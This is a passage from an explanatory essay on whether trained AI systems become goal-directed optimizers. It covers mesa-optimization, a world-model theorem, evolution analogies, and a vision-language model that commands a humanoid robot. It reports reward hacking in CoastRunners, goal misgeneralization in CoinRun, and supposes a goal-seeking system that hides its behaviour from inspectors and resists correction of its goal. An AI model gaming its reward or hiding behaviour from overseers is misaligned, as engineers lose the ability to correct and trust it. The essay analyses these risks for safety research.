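Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With one situation, the best amount of search is half a unit, which adds almost nothing to the 10,000 units that tuning alone provides. With 100 situations, tuning alone provides 100 units for each, while a system that does 50 units of search gets 75 from tuning and 50 from search, for a total of 125. With 200 situations, tuning alone provides 50 units for each, while a system that relies entirely on search gets 100. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. One is that the effort needed to find a search procedure hardly depends on how varied the situations are.

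Other features of training may matter too:

- **Pressure for simplicity.** A general method for getting through mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze, so training that favours simple networks may favour search.
- **Memory.** A network that can store intermediate results has more time to complete a search.
- **Time limits.** A penalty for slow computation favours responses prepared during training.
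- **Reachability.** Training usually changes a network gradually, so it may never find a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place.

The racing drone and the Sokoban networks fit these expectations. The drone's policy had neither varied tasks nor a memory, while most of the Sokoban networks had both. But two cases can't show which condition mattered, and one Sokoban network planned without a memory.

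The Sokoban network doesn't fully meet the definition of an optimizer, because researchers found no separate score for each plan. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent goal.

If training does produce an optimizer, that optimizer might have the wrong objective. For example, a network rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red might plan routes to doors or to red things. In CoinRun, a trained network has already headed for the wrong place, but a network that also planned could find new routes there when someone blocked its path.

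### What a general agent has to learn

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result that supports part of this reply. An agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment, however it was trained. Brooks had argued that intelligent behaviour could do without such models. For the theorem, a *world model* is an estimate of the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another state. It rests on these assumptions:

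- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent observes the whole state and responds in a fixed way to each history and goal.
- It receives its goal as an input. Goals can be sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences.
- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

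A researcher who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then work out each probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose an action succeeds 80% of the time, and an agent is always within 10% of the best possible success rate. If the agent can handle goals with 11 subgoals, the error in its model of that action is at most 0.19. With 101 subgoals, the error is at most 0.06. Agents that are more reliable or can handle longer goals must therefore have learned more accurate models.

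The proof works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a door 80% of the time. The researcher tells it to do one of two things: press a red button and then open the door at most k times in 100 pulls, or press a blue button and then open it more than k times. When k is 50, a competent robot presses blue, because it will almost certainly get more than 50 openings. When k is 95, it presses red. It switches when k is close to 80, so the researcher can estimate the lever's reliability from the robot's choices, without looking inside the network.

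Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't observe everything, and shows that a smaller range of goals is enough.

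The theorem gives no reason to expect such a model in an ordinary walking policy, which accepts commanded speeds rather than long sequences of subgoals. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent need not learn a world model if it only has to achieve goals on its next step. But the reply is right that a system that could take on almost any long task would have to know a great deal about what its actions lead to.

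A world model predicts outcomes but doesn't rank them, so having one is not the same as having a goal. A weather forecast, for example, gives the chance of rain, not whether rain is desirable. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem without any planning.

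In the theorem, the same agent, with the same knowledge, pursues whichever goal its user supplies. This is much closer to Bostrom's picture than a walking robot is. If engineers build such agents, the orthogonality thesis will describe them well for the range of goals they can handle. The theorem doesn't establish whether such an agent also has a lasting goal of its own. The theorem's assumptions also exclude permanent shutdown, because an agent switched off for good can't return to any other state. It therefore can't show that a general agent would learn to avoid being switched off.

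### Evolution as a comparison

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate their idea with evolution, the best-known case of a process without foresight that produced planners with goals of their own. Plants spread their genes through fixed responses, while people can make plans, including plans to have no children.

LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who described organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". For example, a person whose diet has too many calories and too few vitamins doesn't start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. Human taste evolved under different conditions and doesn't adjust to what would now be good for survival.

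In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue that when organisms behave adaptively other than by chance, it is because past selection shaped them and present conditions resemble past ones in the relevant ways. Similarly, ANYmal can walk on a muddy hillside because training in simulation shaped its responses and the hillside is enough like the simulated ground for those responses to work. Neither an animal's taste for sugar nor the robot's high step has to involve calculating fitness or reward.

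The comparison shows that optimization can produce both planners and systems that only respond. It doesn't show which a particular training run will produce, and evolution differs from training in ways that affect the answer. Hubinger and colleagues point out that evolution selects DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly. This creates pressure toward compact designs, which may favour general search procedures. Training sets each weight in a network directly, so it lacks this pressure.

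Quintin Pope makes another objection in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* Evolution adjusts genes once per generation. Each brain starts from scratch, and most of what it learns over a lifetime dies with it. AI training normally keeps adjusting the same network, so what the network learns isn't lost between updates. The network that chose between levers is a partial exception, because its memory started fresh in every episode while its weights carried over.

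Engineers also choose the training environment and the reward, which nobody did for human evolution. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* therefore compares training to dog breeding and argues that the comparison is fairly reassuring, because most breeds rarely attack people unprompted. Training is also more precise than breeding, since it adjusts every weight in a helpful direction without waiting for a lucky mutation.

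Engineers do control what earns reward, but that doesn't guarantee control over what the trained system pursues. Langosco and colleagues rewarded their network for getting the coin, but it learned to run to the wall. The essay itself acknowledges that a language model can represent what its developers want without being motivated by it. Engineers can also choose the wrong reward.

### Harm without a goal at run time

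OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a system trained to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the system found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the system scored about 20% more than human players on average.

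The boat's policy need not have represented its score or compared circling with racing. Training could have produced a set of responses to the targets that happened to keep the boat in the lagoon. A physical boat with the same responses would do the same damage whether or not it had a goal.

Harm of this kind can also spread beyond a single machine. Thorstad mentions an experiment by Shah and colleagues in which an agent learned to harvest trees as fast as possible where they were plentiful. When it moved to a new environment, it caused deforestation. A habit of chopping whenever a tree is in reach would have this effect, though an observer might take it for a drive to acquire resources.

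Engineers can correct the problem more easily if the boat has no goal. A boat that only responds to targets won't look for a way round a barrier across the lagoon or hide its circling from an inspector, unless training happened to reward those responses too. Its engineers can watch what it does, correct the reward and train it again. They can't rely on these methods with a system that predicts how they will react and prefers to keep its goal.

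### A vision-language model in command of a humanoid

A controller with no goal of its own can also carry out the goals of another system. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HITCH*, describe a Unitree G1 humanoid that takes its orders from a *vision-language model*, a network that processes both images and text. The robot has three layers:

| Part | How it got its abilities | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
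| Vision-language model | Pretraining, then imitation of programs that solve tasks | The instruction, camera images, the state of the body and its own earlier steps |
| Motion planner | Conventional engineering | A command from the model |
| Tracker | Reinforcement learning to follow human motion, then training on the planner's movements | The movement that every joint should follow |

Suppose the instruction is to carry a box to another table. The model picks points on the box in its camera image, and a depth sensor returns their positions in space. The model then issues a command, such as a height for the pelvis, a lean of the torso and a path for each hand. The planner turns the command into a whole-body movement, and the tracker drives the joints 50 times a second while keeping the robot balanced. After each command, the model receives a new image and a comparison of the requested posture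 with the one the robot reached, so it can detect that something has blocked a hand.

Without any training data from real robots, the system completed 13 of 20 attempts to carry a box and 6 of 10 attempts to walk to a goal on the physical robot. On SIMPLE, a set of simulated tasks, it succeeded in 51% of attempts without having practised the tasks, and in 95% after training on five examples of each. When the team removed its ability to measure positions, its success rate without practice fell to 2.8%.

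The goal of moving the box is in the top layer. If a person names a different table in the instruction, the model has the information to choose a different destination. The tracker has no input for the instruction, the box or the table, and its behaviour changes only when the planner sends it a different movement. If the planner sent it movements that led to the wrong table, it would carry the box there just as steadily, as ANYmal would walk off a cliff if commanded to.

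It is less certain whether the vision-language model holds the goal in the most demanding sense. It represents the instruction, measures the scene and checks its results, and its success on new tasks suggests that it does more than replay memorized sequences. But it learned by copying programs, and may have learned a flexible routine of measuring, approaching and grasping that doesn't involve comparing the outcomes of different commands. Lu and colleagues don't report a test that separates these possibilities. One test would be to tell the model partway through a task that the box must not reach the table, and see whether it stops.

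The arguments about self-preservation and power therefore apply, if at all, to the model that gives the commands. The evidence of reward-seeking in language models is also relevant to that layer, though HITCH's model learned its robot skills by imitation, not from reward. The tracker gives the robot the physical ability to carry out the model's commands. During training, Lu and colleagues pushed on the simulated robot's torso and hands so that it would learn to exert the force needed to open doors, and the robot could use the same force when following a harmful command.

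The layers also work at very different speeds. The model spends seconds on each decision, and the robot finishes a command before the model sees the result. Lu and colleagues note that some errors made in that interval, such as knocking an object off a table, can't be undone. A check on the model's instructions and plans could run between commands, but a check that stops an arm before it hits someone has to run while the tracker is moving the arm.
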